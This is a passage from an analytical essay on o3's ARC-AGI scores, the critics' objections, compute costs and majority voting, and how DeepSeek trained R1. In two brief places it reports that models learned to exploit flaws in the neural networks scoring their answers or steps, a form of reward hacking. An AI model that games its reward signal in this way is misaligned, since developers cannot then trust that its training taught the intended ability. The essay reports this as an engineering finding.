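Marcus responded the next day in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*. He called the best results "truly impressive" and singled out ARC and FrontierMath, but complained that OpenAI had staged a curated demonstration of a product the public could not try. Everything OpenAI showed involved mathematics, programming or IQ-style puzzles, for which a company can generate practice problems in advance, and he saw no evidence that o3 would be reliable on open-ended tasks.

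This was a reasonable limit to put on the result, and it fits OpenAI's finding that human raters did not prefer o1-preview on some language tasks. His other argument was weaker. He took the absence of the GPT-5 name as a strong hint that the model's scope was limited. Mowshowitz answered that a company can develop both lines of models at once and combine them later.

People argued about the ARC result on social media after this first response. A day later, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, Marcus listed what he thought had gone wrong. He accepted that the test was good and that ARC Prize had run it within its rules. Most of his list was about publicity, and he wrote that the problem was "the impression that OpenAI conveyed".

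Marcus began by criticizing the test's name. Brenden Lake, a New York University professor whose group had measured how well people do on ARC, said the test should never have been called ARC-AGI. Marcus added that passing it is at most a necessary condition for AGI, and that it does not test factual accuracy or common sense. Chollet agreed that it was not an "acid test" for AGI. ARC Prize said it had added "AGI" to the name to distinguish the test from other benchmarks called ARC.

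ARC Prize was more responsible than OpenAI for the name ARC-AGI. Willison noticed that nobody on the stream used the term AGI except in the name of the test, whereas ARC Prize had argued that the lack of progress on ARC reflected a lack of progress towards AGI. One can consistently hold that failing a test shows something is missing and that passing it doesn't show everything is there. But the name makes it easy to mistake a pass for the arrival of AGI, and Mowshowitz found several posts calling o3 AGI, including one that an OpenAI employee later deleted.

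Marcus made a more specific complaint about the graphs. OpenAI's showed only its own models, so o3-preview seemed to leap from o1's 32 percent to 75.7 percent. Chollet's version also left out other results, including MIT's, which Marcus placed halfway between o1 and o3. The 2024 leaderboard supports his complaint, though Jeremy Berman's entry would have been a better example. It scored 53.6 percent on the semi-private tasks, almost exactly halfway, while MIT scored 47.5 percent. Compared with Berman's score, o3-preview's gain at low compute is 22 points instead of 44.

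That correction matters for judging how far ARC solvers had come, but less for the argument about reasoning models. Berman and the MIT team had built their systems for these puzzles, while o1 and o3 were general-purpose models, and OpenAI's graph compared those two fairly.

Marcus also wrote that o3 had received no outside scientific scrutiny. This was true of nearly everything in the announcement, though his first post had allowed that the ARC test was arguably an exception. ARC Prize had verified the ARC scores on tasks that OpenAI had not published or written, but it could not verify how the model achieved them. It had not tested a version without the ARC training, an omission that Chollet also regretted.

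Marcus conceded less than Chollet. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025, from Marcus on AI*, he judged all seven of his main predictions for 2024 pretty much right, with "a possible asterisk" for o3. One of his themes had been that the field would remain full of models at about GPT-4's level. His defence relied on OpenAI having announced o3 but not released it, so it would hold only until the release.

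### Doubts about the result itself

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, told New Scientist in *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning* that o3's result was "a very impressive leap in performance". But he thought no one could say how impressive it was without knowing how o1 and o3 worked or whether o3 had practised on such problems, and he wanted to wait for an open-source replication.

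LeCun's position barely changed. At the CES trade show on 8 January 2025, he argued that continued scaling of text-based language models would not be enough on its own, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*. That claim is compatible with o3's gains, which OpenAI credited to reinforcement learning. ARC-AGI's coloured-grid puzzles also test little understanding of the physical world, his main concern.

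Noam Brown of OpenAI thought people were reading too much into the ARC score. He wrote that people have long treated beating a benchmark as proof of superintelligence, only to be underwhelmed by the model that does it. He added that Chollet and Knoop had always been clear that beating ARC would not imply AGI. His colleague Jason Wei was less restrained about the pace of progress, pointing out that only three months separated o1 from o3. The safety researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) replied that OpenAI had delayed announcing o1 for safety testing but had announced o3 before testing its safety. Zvi put the real gap at four or five months, which is still fast.

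Mikel Bober-Irizar, an AI researcher, challenged the score after studying the 34 public puzzles that o3-preview failed. He found that language models do much worse on larger grids, while size makes no difference to people. When he enlarged the puzzles without changing their solutions, o1-mini solved 80 percent fewer of them. He suggested that o3 was the first model able to read grids of the usual size reliably. If so, part of the sudden jump in the score came from crossing that threshold in perception, and reasoning had improved less than it seemed.

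His finding also weakens the critics' earlier case. Chollet had told Patel that the grids were small and easy for a language model to process, and that unfamiliarity was the only real obstacle. If earlier models often failed because they lost track of the cells, their low scores were poor evidence that they could not reason about new problems. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* asked in January 2025 whether o3's success showed intelligence or showed that ARC was of limited use for measuring it. Bober-Irizar's experiment raises the same question about earlier models' failures.

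## The objection that o3 bought its score with attempts and money

o3-preview's two scores on the semi-private puzzles, 75.7 and 87.5 percent, came from the same model. At low compute it attempted each puzzle six times, and at high compute 1,024 times. As Mitchell understood the procedure in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, the attempts that went into each majority vote were independent. The extra attempts made the higher score very expensive, and some critics felt that the expense took away much of the achievement.

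### What each puzzle cost

By ARC Prize's count, o3-preview generated 33.5 million tokens (words and word fragments) on the 100 semi-private puzzles at low compute and 5.7 billion at high compute, or about 56,000 per attempt in both cases. The high setting therefore added attempts without giving the model more room to reason in each one. It made 1,024 attempts per puzzle instead of six, about 171 times as many, which explains almost all of the roughly 172-fold difference in compute that ARC Prize reported.

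In December 2024 the estimated cost at low compute was about $20 per puzzle. OpenAI gave no price for the high setting, but it used 172 times as much compute, which implies about $3,440 per puzzle and agrees with the "several thousands of dollars" that Mitchell reported. Willison did the same calculation for the 400 public puzzles and got about $1.15 million. Mitchell was amazed that anyone would spend over a million dollars on "100 little puzzles", but by this arithmetic the 100 semi-private puzzles would have cost only about $344,000.

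All these figures were guesses at a retail price, because OpenAI never sold o3-preview. The o3 it released in April 2025 used less test-time compute, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). In March 2025 ARC Prize noticed that OpenAI charged about ten times as much for o1-pro, a weaker model, as ARC Prize had assumed for o3. It switched to the o1-pro price until OpenAI published a real one, which raised its estimate for the low setting from $20 to $200 per puzzle. Toby Ord (2025), a senior researcher at Oxford University, inferred that the estimate for the high setting had risen from $3,000 to $30,000. That spring, ARC Prize estimated $20,000 for the high setting in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), its report on the second version of the test. In December 2025 it switched again, basing its estimates on the price of OpenAI's o3-pro.

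| Date of estimate | Price basis | 6 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Provisional | about $20 | about $3,400 |
| March to May 2025 | o1-pro | about $200 | $20,000 to $30,000 |
| December 2025 | o3-pro, $80 per million tokens | $26 | $4,560 |

The cost estimates rose tenfold and then fell most of the way back, although the computation never changed. That is a good reason to prefer Ord's other comparison, which doesn't depend on price. He calculated that o3-preview, at high compute, wrote about 137 pages per attempt and about 43 million words per puzzle across all its attempts, nearly as many as the 44 million in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. His 10-year-old child could solve such puzzles in about four minutes. Ord granted that the result was something, but said it was "not how intelligence solves the puzzle".

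The comparison to an encyclopedia applies only to the high setting. Six attempts come to about 250,000 words, which is closer to a long novel. That is still excessive for a child's puzzle, but six attempts were enough to solve three-quarters of the set.

Ord also wrote in April 2025 that o3-preview was barely above the trend of the o1 models after accounting for the new prices. The later repricing undoes most of that argument. His remaining reason for discounting the gain, that o3-preview had trained on ARC tasks, doesn't depend on cost.

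### What a majority vote can do

More attempts do not always help. A majority vote finds the right answer only if that answer is the most frequent one. Suppose a model solves a certain puzzle in 30 percent of its attempts. In one case, its errors are spread evenly over 14 different wrong grids, each with a 5 percent chance. In the other, it has a favourite mistake that turns up 45 percent of the time, and its remaining errors are all different. If ties are broken at random, these are the chances that the submitted answer is right:

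| Errors | 1 attempt | 6 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over 14 wrong grids | 30% | 54% | almost 100% |
| One favourite mistake | 30% | 33% | almost 0% |

With 1,024 attempts, the right grid gets about 307 votes in both cases. In the first, each wrong grid gets about 51. In the second, the favourite mistake gets about 461 and wins practically every time, so the extra money turns a puzzle the model sometimes solves into one it always fails. (ARC allows two guesses per test grid, and a solver that submitted its two most frequent answers would rescue this puzzle.)

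So the 87.5 percent score reflects an ability that money can't buy directly. On most of the puzzles, the right grid must have been the model's most common answer, or close to it. The extra attempts mainly reduced the effect of chance in a small sample. They could not get a correct answer chosen if the model rarely found it.

This also limits how much the method can gain from more attempts. Making 171 times as many attempts raised the score by 12 points, or about 1.6 points per doubling, compared with about 3 for Greenblatt's Python programs. Some of that slowdown is natural near the top of any test, but puzzles on which o3's most common answer was wrong would have stayed unsolved however many attempts it made.

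### The phrase "brute force"

Taken literally, brute force means trying every possible answer. There are 10^100 ways to fill a 10 by 10 grid in ten colours, so 1,024 blind guesses would have about a 1 in 10^97 chance of including the right one. Even with 96 of the 100 cells already correct, there would be 10,000 ways to fill the other four. Blind guesses would also almost never repeat, so a vote among them could not single out an answer.

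A more realistic kind of brute force searches short programs instead of grids. The winner of the 2020 competition did this, and Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's report on o3 that "basic brute enumeration" had reached up to 50 percent on ARC years earlier. It is a real weakness of the first test if a method that nobody considers intelligent can solve half the puzzles. But program search, unlike a vote, can run each program on the demonstrations and discard those that fail, so it needs to find the right program only once. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of being right, 1,024 attempts would include a correct one more than 99.99 percent of the time, but a vote would still choose a wrong answer if one were more common than the correct answer.

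Chollet seems right to say, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." Greenblatt got 43 percent on the semi-private puzzles with GPT-4o, using 2,048 programs per puzzle and the demonstrations to check them against. o3-preview got 75.7 percent with six answers per puzzle, although each answer was about 56,000 tokens long.

When Mitchell first used the phrase, she meant the 1,024 long attempts, which she thought defeated the purpose of the test. She later preferred "heuristic search", in which an imperfect guide, here a trained network, steers the search towards promising possibilities. That term fairly describes how the model writes each attempt. It fits the vote less well, because a heuristic search normally uses what it has found to decide where to look next, and none of the 1,024 attempts used the results of the others. The two terms are also closer in meaning than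 they sound. Mitchell's example of heuristic search was the chess computer Deep Blue, and Willison said that Chollet's account of o3 reminded him of a brute-force chess computer.

In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Ord noted that each equal gain in OpenAI's graphs for o1 multiplies the cost, and called this the "characteristic signature of brute force". He compared OpenAI's curve with the very similar curves from *Large Language Monkeys*, an experiment that ran ordinary language models up to thousands of times per problem and kept the best solution.

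Ord was careful not to conclude that o1 and o3 were brute force, since sophisticated methods can also have exponential costs. He guessed that o1 did better than brute force, or OpenAI would not have needed so long to develop it, but he thought the published data could hardly show this. The public results for o1 and o3-preview do not overlap in cost, so outsiders could not compare the two on equal terms, although Ord presumed that OpenAI had the data to do so. He wanted companies to plot their models next to brute-force and human results over the same range of costs. The shape of the curve therefore can't settle whether the models used brute force, and the comparison with Greenblatt is better evidence.

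### Impractical or unintelligent

Two different objections underlie the argument about words. The practical one is that nobody would pay thousands of dollars to solve a puzzle that a person can solve for a few dollars. Ord put the human price at $3, and Chollet put it at about $5, which is what ARC Prize had paid. Chollet agreed that o3-preview wasn't economical yet, but expected its cost to fall dramatically within months or years.

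The other objection comes from defining intelligence as efficiency. On this view, a system that writes an encyclopedia's worth of text to solve a child's puzzle is less intelligent than the child, regardless of who pays for it or how often it is right.

Chollet's original theory gives this second objection less support than one might expect, because his 2019 formula leaves out computation. ARC Prize had started to change this before o3 appeared. In its September 2024 report on o1, it called efficiency "critical to the definition of AGI", so it did not invent the standard to discount o3's success. When ARC Prize launched the second version of the test in March 2025, it described the efficiency with which abilities are "acquired and deployed" as a defining part of intelligence. Including deployment was new, since the 2019 formula covers only how efficiently abilities are acquired.

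There is a good argument for taking resources into account. With unlimited resources, a brute-force search could eventually solve ARC. ARC Prize wrote, in a passage that The Decoder quoted, that intelligence means finding the solution "efficiently, not exhaustively". A test that ignores resources can't distinguish an efficient solution from an exhaustive search.

But ARC Prize measures efficiency in dollars, which are a strange unit for intelligence. It uses them because it finds cost the easiest thing to compare between people and machines. As a result, o3-preview's measured efficiency fell tenfold in March 2025 because OpenAI had put a high price on another product. The $5 figure for humans is also odd, since most of it is wages, and Chollet noted that a person uses only cents' worth of energy on a puzzle. Comparing computation directly would make more sense, but nobody knows how much a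 brain does.

### The same score for less money

Ord estimated how long the practical objection would last. By Epoch AI's figures at the time, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, and compute itself got about 1.4 times cheaper, so costs fell roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold drop takes five years. Ord thought OpenAI had shown what would be affordable in 2030, and that people were wrong to see the gap between o1 and o3 as three months of progress. His best guess was that AI would score above 88 percent at the same cost as a human in less than six years.

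The cost came down much faster:

| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| Inkling | July 2026 | 79.5% | $0.30 |
| o3-preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | November 2025 | 87.5% | probably about $44 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |

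Gemini 3 Pro matched o3-preview's low-compute score 11 months later, at about a fiftieth of the cost. GPT-5.2 Pro beat the high-compute score after a year, at about 1/390 of the cost. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, a newsletter article, called the gain in efficiency "stark". GPT-5.2 Pro still cost almost four times Ord's $3, but seven months later Inkling came within eight points of o3-preview's best score at a tenth of Ord's figure. The Gemini figures are from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), and those for GPT-5.2 Pro and Inkling are ARC Prize's verified results.

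The 390-fold drop in cost exaggerates how much cheaper AI in general became, because making 1,024 attempts and taking a vote was a very wasteful way to gain 12 points. Later models still waste many tokens when they reason for longer than a puzzle requires. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens, while Deep Think, Google's longer-reasoning system, used 138,000. For comparison, o3-preview averaged 57 million tokens per puzzle at high compute.

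In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) give Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate of the wider trend. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. The decline was fastest when a score was new, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The ARC figures follow a similar pattern. At the 75 percent level, the cost fell about 50-fold in the first 11 months and less than twofold in the next eight, although Inkling's score was also a little higher.

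Other estimates of the yearly fall in price are smaller. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a five- to tenfold drop a year for a given level of performance. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusted posted prices for model quality and found that they only about halved each year. It also found that the buyer's price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use so many more tokens. ARC Prize's costs are per puzzle, so they already include those extra tokens, but they show the current cost of matching an old result. Getting a new one can still be expensive. Two runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the third version of the test cost $26,000 and $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

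The practical objection no longer holds on ARC-AGI-1. Inkling's cost of $0.30 is about a seventeenth of what ARC Prize paid people. The two people who tried the private puzzles were still more accurate, but few buyers would pay 17 times as much for the extra accuracy.

The objection about intelligence is harder to settle. If dollars measure efficiency, as ARC Prize proposed, then AI has overtaken people on most of these puzzles. In January 2026, however, Chollet and his colleagues wrote that the remaining accuracy gap for their grand prize was mainly an engineering problem, but that the efficiency gap was still "bottlenecked by fundamental science and new ideas". Six months later, their view of the efficiency gap looked too pessimistic, at least for the first test. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the competition's computing budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about $0.42 each, and Inkling cost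 less than that. However, its score was below the 85 percent needed for the prize, and it did not have to run under competition rules.

But none of these prices include training, which Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence takes into account. A model can be cheap to run on ARC puzzles because its developer gave it a lot of practice on similar ones. Chollet's formula puts that practice in the denominator, so it lowers the model's measured intelligence, however little each answer costs.

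## DeepSeek-R1 and the question of how reasoning models work

In December 2024, Chollet conjectured that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, and he compared it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. Before each move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of possible continuations. A neural network estimates how good each position is, and the program spends most of its effort on the branches that look best. By analogy, o3 would write several candidates for its next reasoning step, an evaluator model would score them, and o3 would continue only the promising ones.

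Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who writes the newsletter Interconnects, rejected this the same day in *OpenAI's o3* (2024). He thought one language model writing one text from beginning to end could explain both o1 and o3. If the model makes a mistake, it can write "wait" and try something else later in the same text, so it needs neither a search tree nor a second model. Lambert sympathized with people who believed the models used search, because he had believed it himself when o1 came out.

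The price of o3-preview had seemed to support Chollet. At o1's rate of $60 per million tokens, the roughly $5,000 spent on each puzzle would buy about 80 million tokens, far more than a model could write in one text. But Lambert pointed out that these tokens were split across 1,024 attempts, which leaves about 78,000 for each, a plausible length for one chain of thought.

OpenAI's graph of o1's accuracy against test-time compute had also seemed to imply that OpenAI had a way to control how much the model searched. Shortly before the o3 announcement, Lambert described how to produce such a graph without that control in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024). OpenAI could have had the model answer each question many times, grouped the answers by length and plotted each group's accuracy.

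Lambert saw "no evidence other than hearsay" that o3 used tree search, but said he was uncertain about the details. Mitchell quoted both him and Chollet in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* and wrote that she was not sure who was correct. Chollet's claim that a hybrid system had solved ARC depended on whether o3 used tree search.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek released R1 a month later, on 20 January 2025, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. A peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* on 17 September. It describes both R1, the finished product, and R1-Zero, the experiment behind it, in which DeepSeek tried to teach reasoning by reinforcement learning alone.

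DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and e-books. Developers usually train such a model on example answers next. DeepSeek skipped that stage because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. It prompted the model to write out its reasoning before its answer, but gave no advice on how to reason.

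At each training step, the model received 32 questions whose answers a program could check, such as math problems with a single result or programming problems with test cases. It wrote 16 answers to each question. The program gave one reward for a correct result and another for following the required format. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score the answers, because it had found that a model learns to exploit such a network's flaws during training. It also left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically.

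The next step turns the rewards into a training signal by comparing each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and all eight follow the format, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43.

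| Answers | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| 6 wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training then makes every token in the two right answers a little more probable and every token in the six wrong ones a little less probable. The method limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, usually of similar size, to predict the reward. Using the group average instead makes that network unnecessary.

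A correct answer counts for more when fewer of the eight answers are correct. Its advantage is 2.65 if it is the only correct one and 0.38 if it is one of seven. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

So the starting model has to be good enough to succeed occasionally. With 16 attempts, a model that solves a problem 10 percent of the time has about an 81 percent chance of at least one success, but a model that solves it 1 percent of the time has only a 15 percent chance. DeepSeek had first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully, while models with 32 billion or more did improve. This qualifies the critics' case against scaling, because although bigger models had not learned to reason well from pre-training alone, a large base model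 seems to have made the next stage work.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, or 86.7 percent with a majority vote. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first and surged after step 8,000.

DeepSeek called this "self-evolution", which is mostly fair, since the checking program did not assess the content or length of the reasoning. But the researchers helped the process along by doubling the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when both length and accuracy jumped.

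The base model may also have had a head start. DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To test how much this mattered, DeepSeek applied the method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1. It scored 22.3 percent on AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the standard instruction-tuned version. R1 solved 75 percent of the 2025 AIME, which took place after its training, compared with 80 percent for o1. Memorised answers can't explain that score. Researchers still dispute whether such training creates new ability or brings out what the base model already had.

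### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese while the model was reasoning. To make a usable product, DeepSeek went back to the base model and added several training stages. The table shows the effect of each stage on AIME and ArenaHard, a test in which another model judges answers to general requests.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | ArenaHard |
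|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | Base model trained on thousands of readable examples | 59.0% | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | Base model trained on 800,000 examples, including writing and factual questions | 78.1% | 75.6 |
| R1 | More reinforcement learning, partly on human preferences | 79.8% | 92.3 |

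Much of the material in these examples came from the models themselves. For the first set, DeepSeek kept correct answers from R1-Zero, which people and another model then rewrote in a conversational style. For the second set, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct chains of thought from the model at the previous stage.

This work added less than two points on AIME, and R1 did worse than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad. It improved R1 most at answering ordinary requests. R1's reasoning also uses "I" much more often than R1-Zero's, because DeepSeek thought users would like it. Guo and colleagues warned that this style might earn unwarranted trust, and that it mainly reflects their own engineering rather than human-like intelligence.

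They put the cost of training both models at $294,000, not counting the base model.

### Tree search at DeepSeek, and o3

DeepSeek had also tried the approach that Chollet attributed to o3. Its researchers had a model break answers into steps and used Monte Carlo tree search to explore them, with a second network estimating the value of each partial answer. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, and when the researchers limited the number of branches, the search often got stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a network to judge unfinished reasoning. The search could improve answers from an already trained model, but they could not get the model to keep improving by learning from its own searches.

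Rewarding individual steps did not work well either. The researchers found it hard to define a step or to tell whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the network that scored the steps.

Guo and colleagues noted that their failures don't prove these methods can't work. Their success with a simpler method is stronger evidence against the need for tree search. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME and o1 scored 79.2 percent, so a model can reach o1's level in mathematics without it. In *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, Lambert called R1 a true replication of o1. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) says other researchers had tried more complicated designs and credits R1's release with making the right direction clear.

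R1-Zero did not need the additional models and human data that even people who doubted the search theory had expected. Lambert had guessed that OpenAI used language models to find mistakes in o1's reasoning and suggest a better next step. Mitchell had presumed that o1 and o3 learned from large collections of human reasoning and used a separate model to evaluate each chain of thought.

This evidence does not show how o3 worked. R1 scored only 15.8 percent on ARC-AGI-1, so DeepSeek had not reproduced the result that Chollet was trying to explain, and OpenAI could have added a search after o1. But R1 made Lambert's account more likely. That account fits the token counts and McAleese's statement that o3 came from scaling up o1's training. Chollet's account required an extra component, and outsiders had no direct evidence of one.

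DeepSeek published R1's parameters for anyone to download, and the model shows its whole chain of thought. This allowed Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) to study its reasoning text directly in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with o1. But DeepSeek did not release everything needed to train R1 from scratch, so outsiders could examine the model's output more easily than its training data.

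### ARC Prize's analysis of R1-Zero

Mike Knoop published ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) on 29 January. He gave these results for the semi-private puzzles:

| System | Score | Average tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 14% | 11,000 | $0.11 |
| R1 | 15.8% | 6,000 | $0.06 |
| o1, low setting | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| o1, medium setting | 31% | 13,000 | $0.79 |
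| o1, high setting | 35% | 22,000 | $1.31 |

Knoop called the DeepSeek models competitive with o1, which is generous, since o1 at its high setting scored more than twice as high as R1. R1's gains over GPT-4o were also very uneven. It scored about three times as high on ARC and more than eight times as high on AIME. Mathematics was a large part of R1's training, while the practice puzzles DeepSeek describes include ciphers, logic puzzles and arithmetic games but no ARC-style grids. That fits ARC Prize's view in September that reasoning models improve most on problems like those they have practised.

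Knoop compared R1-Zero with R1. Their ARC scores differed by two points, which means little on 100 puzzles. In ARC Prize's tests, R1-Zero also showed little of the incoherence that DeepSeek had described. Knoop concluded that where answers are easy to check, a model can learn accurate and readable reasoning without human examples. He thought human examples were still necessary for reasoning across many subjects, but he regarded R1-Zero as the more important model because it suggested a way to scale with "zero human bottlenecks".

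That phrase goes too far. People wrote many of the questions and reference answers, and most of the text that the base model learned from. R1-Zero removed only the need for people to write worked solutions, though that is still important. Earlier, ARC Prize supposed that systems like o1 learned partly from human experts who labelled the steps in their reasoning.

Knoop still held that scaling up pre-training was not the path to AGI. But he predicted that a scaled-up successor to R1-Zero, which he called "R2-Zero", could beat ARC-AGI-1 without human examples. He was describing a new way to scale language models seven months after helping launch a prize to draw attention to the limits of scaling them. He still left room for the search theory, listing o3-preview's method as "search + sampling" in his table of methods.

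### Marcus on leads and reliability

Marcus used R1 mostly to argue against the American AI companies. In the Spectator article *Has China pulled ahead in the race for AI supremacy?*, he wrote that DeepSeek and another Chinese company had destroyed any pretence of a decisive American lead. In *The 8 things most people missed about DeepSeek*, Marcus (2025) argued that DeepSeek's technique was easy to copy, that everyone was using much the same methods, and that price wars would undercut the profits OpenAI and Anthropic hoped for.

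DeepSeek's own experiments support him on copying. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to imitate R1's answers, without reinforcement learning, and it scored 72.6 percent on AIME. The same base model scored only 47 percent after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Once someone has trained a strong reasoning model and made its reasoning public, others can acquire much of the skill cheaply.

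However, this is an argument about profits. A method that many laboratories can reproduce may be a poor investment for any one of them and still be a real advance. Knoop, by contrast, thought the same openness made AGI more likely to arrive quickly, because more people would now push the method to its limits.

Marcus gave his technical verdict in the title of his newsletter article, *DeepSeek r1 is not smarter than earlier models, just trained more cheaply*. He wrote that R1 did not solve hallucination (confidently stating false things) or unreliability, and brought AGI no closer. He was right that R1 roughly matched o1 rather than surpassing it. He also had a point about reliability, because reasoning for longer doesn't supply a fact that the model never learned. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, R1 answered 30 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 47 percent for o1 and 25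 percent for DeepSeek's ordinary model.

He was less convincing when he said R1 was still expensive to run, because on ARC it cost about a seventh as much per puzzle as o1 at its low setting.

DeepSeek's paper also supports his earlier prediction that progress would be uneven across fields. Guo and colleagues wrote that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that scaling up pure reinforcement learning on these tasks remains an open challenge. The model improved only modestly at software engineering, because the tests take so long to run that the researchers did little training on it.

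### Kambhampati on the checker and the process

In the Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, Kambhampati, who reviewed the Nature paper, described the training as guessing. If the right answer is among the model's 15 or so most likely guesses, the reward makes it the most likely one. If every guess is wrong, the model gets no signal, which also follows from the formula for the advantage.

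His account fits the division of labour he had long recommended between guessing and checking. R1-Zero's training used the same division, but the checking happened during training, before the model was used, and the model gradually learned to make guesses that would pass. On this view, R1's success is not evidence that a language model could have learned to reason without an outside source of truth.

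That is a fair description of the training, but R1 also solved three-quarters of the problems on the 2025 AIME with no program checking its guesses. So the model had learned something that carries over to new questions. Kambhampati's case for outside verification now rests mainly on the guarantee of correctness that only a sound checker can give.

He also objected to reading R1's chain of thought as a record of how it solves a problem. Training rewards every token in a successful answer, including detours and dead ends. He thought it strange to reward only outcomes and then "delude yourself that it learned something about the process".

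But rewarding outcomes can favour good methods on average. Suppose that four of eight answers include a check of the arithmetic and two of those are right, while only one of the four without a check is right. By DeepSeek's formula, the advantages of the four answers with a check add up to +1.03, and those of the other four to −1.03. Training therefore makes checking more common, even though the reward program does not test for it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) defend a similar conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*.

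This reply answers only part of the objection. If a phrase doesn't affect the result, training on average makes it neither more nor less likely, so it can remain in the text without contributing to the answer. The word "wait" may mark a real change of course in one answer and be a habit of style in another, and the reward doesn't depend on which it is.

Kambhampati also said that it is generally impossible to tell from performance on reasoning problems whether a system is reasoning or remembering. He is probably right about a fixed set of published problems, but his group had built its disguised planning puzzles to get around this difficulty, and R1 did far better on them than earlier language models.

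## The objection that o3 was trained for the test, and the April 2025 retest

Chollet's formula counts practice against a system, so it matters how much practice on ARC puzzles o3-preview had before it took the test. OpenAI disclosed little about this. In December 2024 Chollet reported that OpenAI had "trained the o3 we tested on 75% of the Public Training set" and had shared no more details. That set has 400 tasks, so o3-preview trained on 300 of them, the figure Mitchell gave in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*

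Four months later, ARC Prize described the disclosure differently, writing that the training had included 75 percent of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". Taken literally, that means 750 of the 1,000 tasks. Only 800 are public, so OpenAI would have had to use at least 350 of the 400 public evaluation tasks, on which ARC Prize was testing the model. The December wording is almost certainly right, because it is more specific and an OpenAI employee also wrote that the data included a subset of the public training set. The scores also fit it better. A model trained on nearly all the public evaluation tasks should have scored far higher on them than on the semi-private ones, but o3-preview scored only 7 points higher at low compute and 4 at high.

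Some forum commenters suspected that OpenAI had trained on the semi-private tasks as well. The company could have seen them, because ARC Prize had sent them through OpenAI's interface when testing earlier models. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a risk of leakage. But those prompts did not include the answers, and nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI used them.

It is also unclear how OpenAI used the 300 tasks. Mitchell wrote that the company had fine-tuned o3 on them, while Marcus called it pre-training. The OpenAI employee described the model as "fully general", called the ARC tasks a tiny fraction of its training data, and said there had been no extra fine-tuning for the test at the end. OpenAI could still have used the tasks for reinforcement learning, since a program can check ARC answers automatically, and even 300 puzzles might teach a model a good deal that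 way.

### What the rules allow

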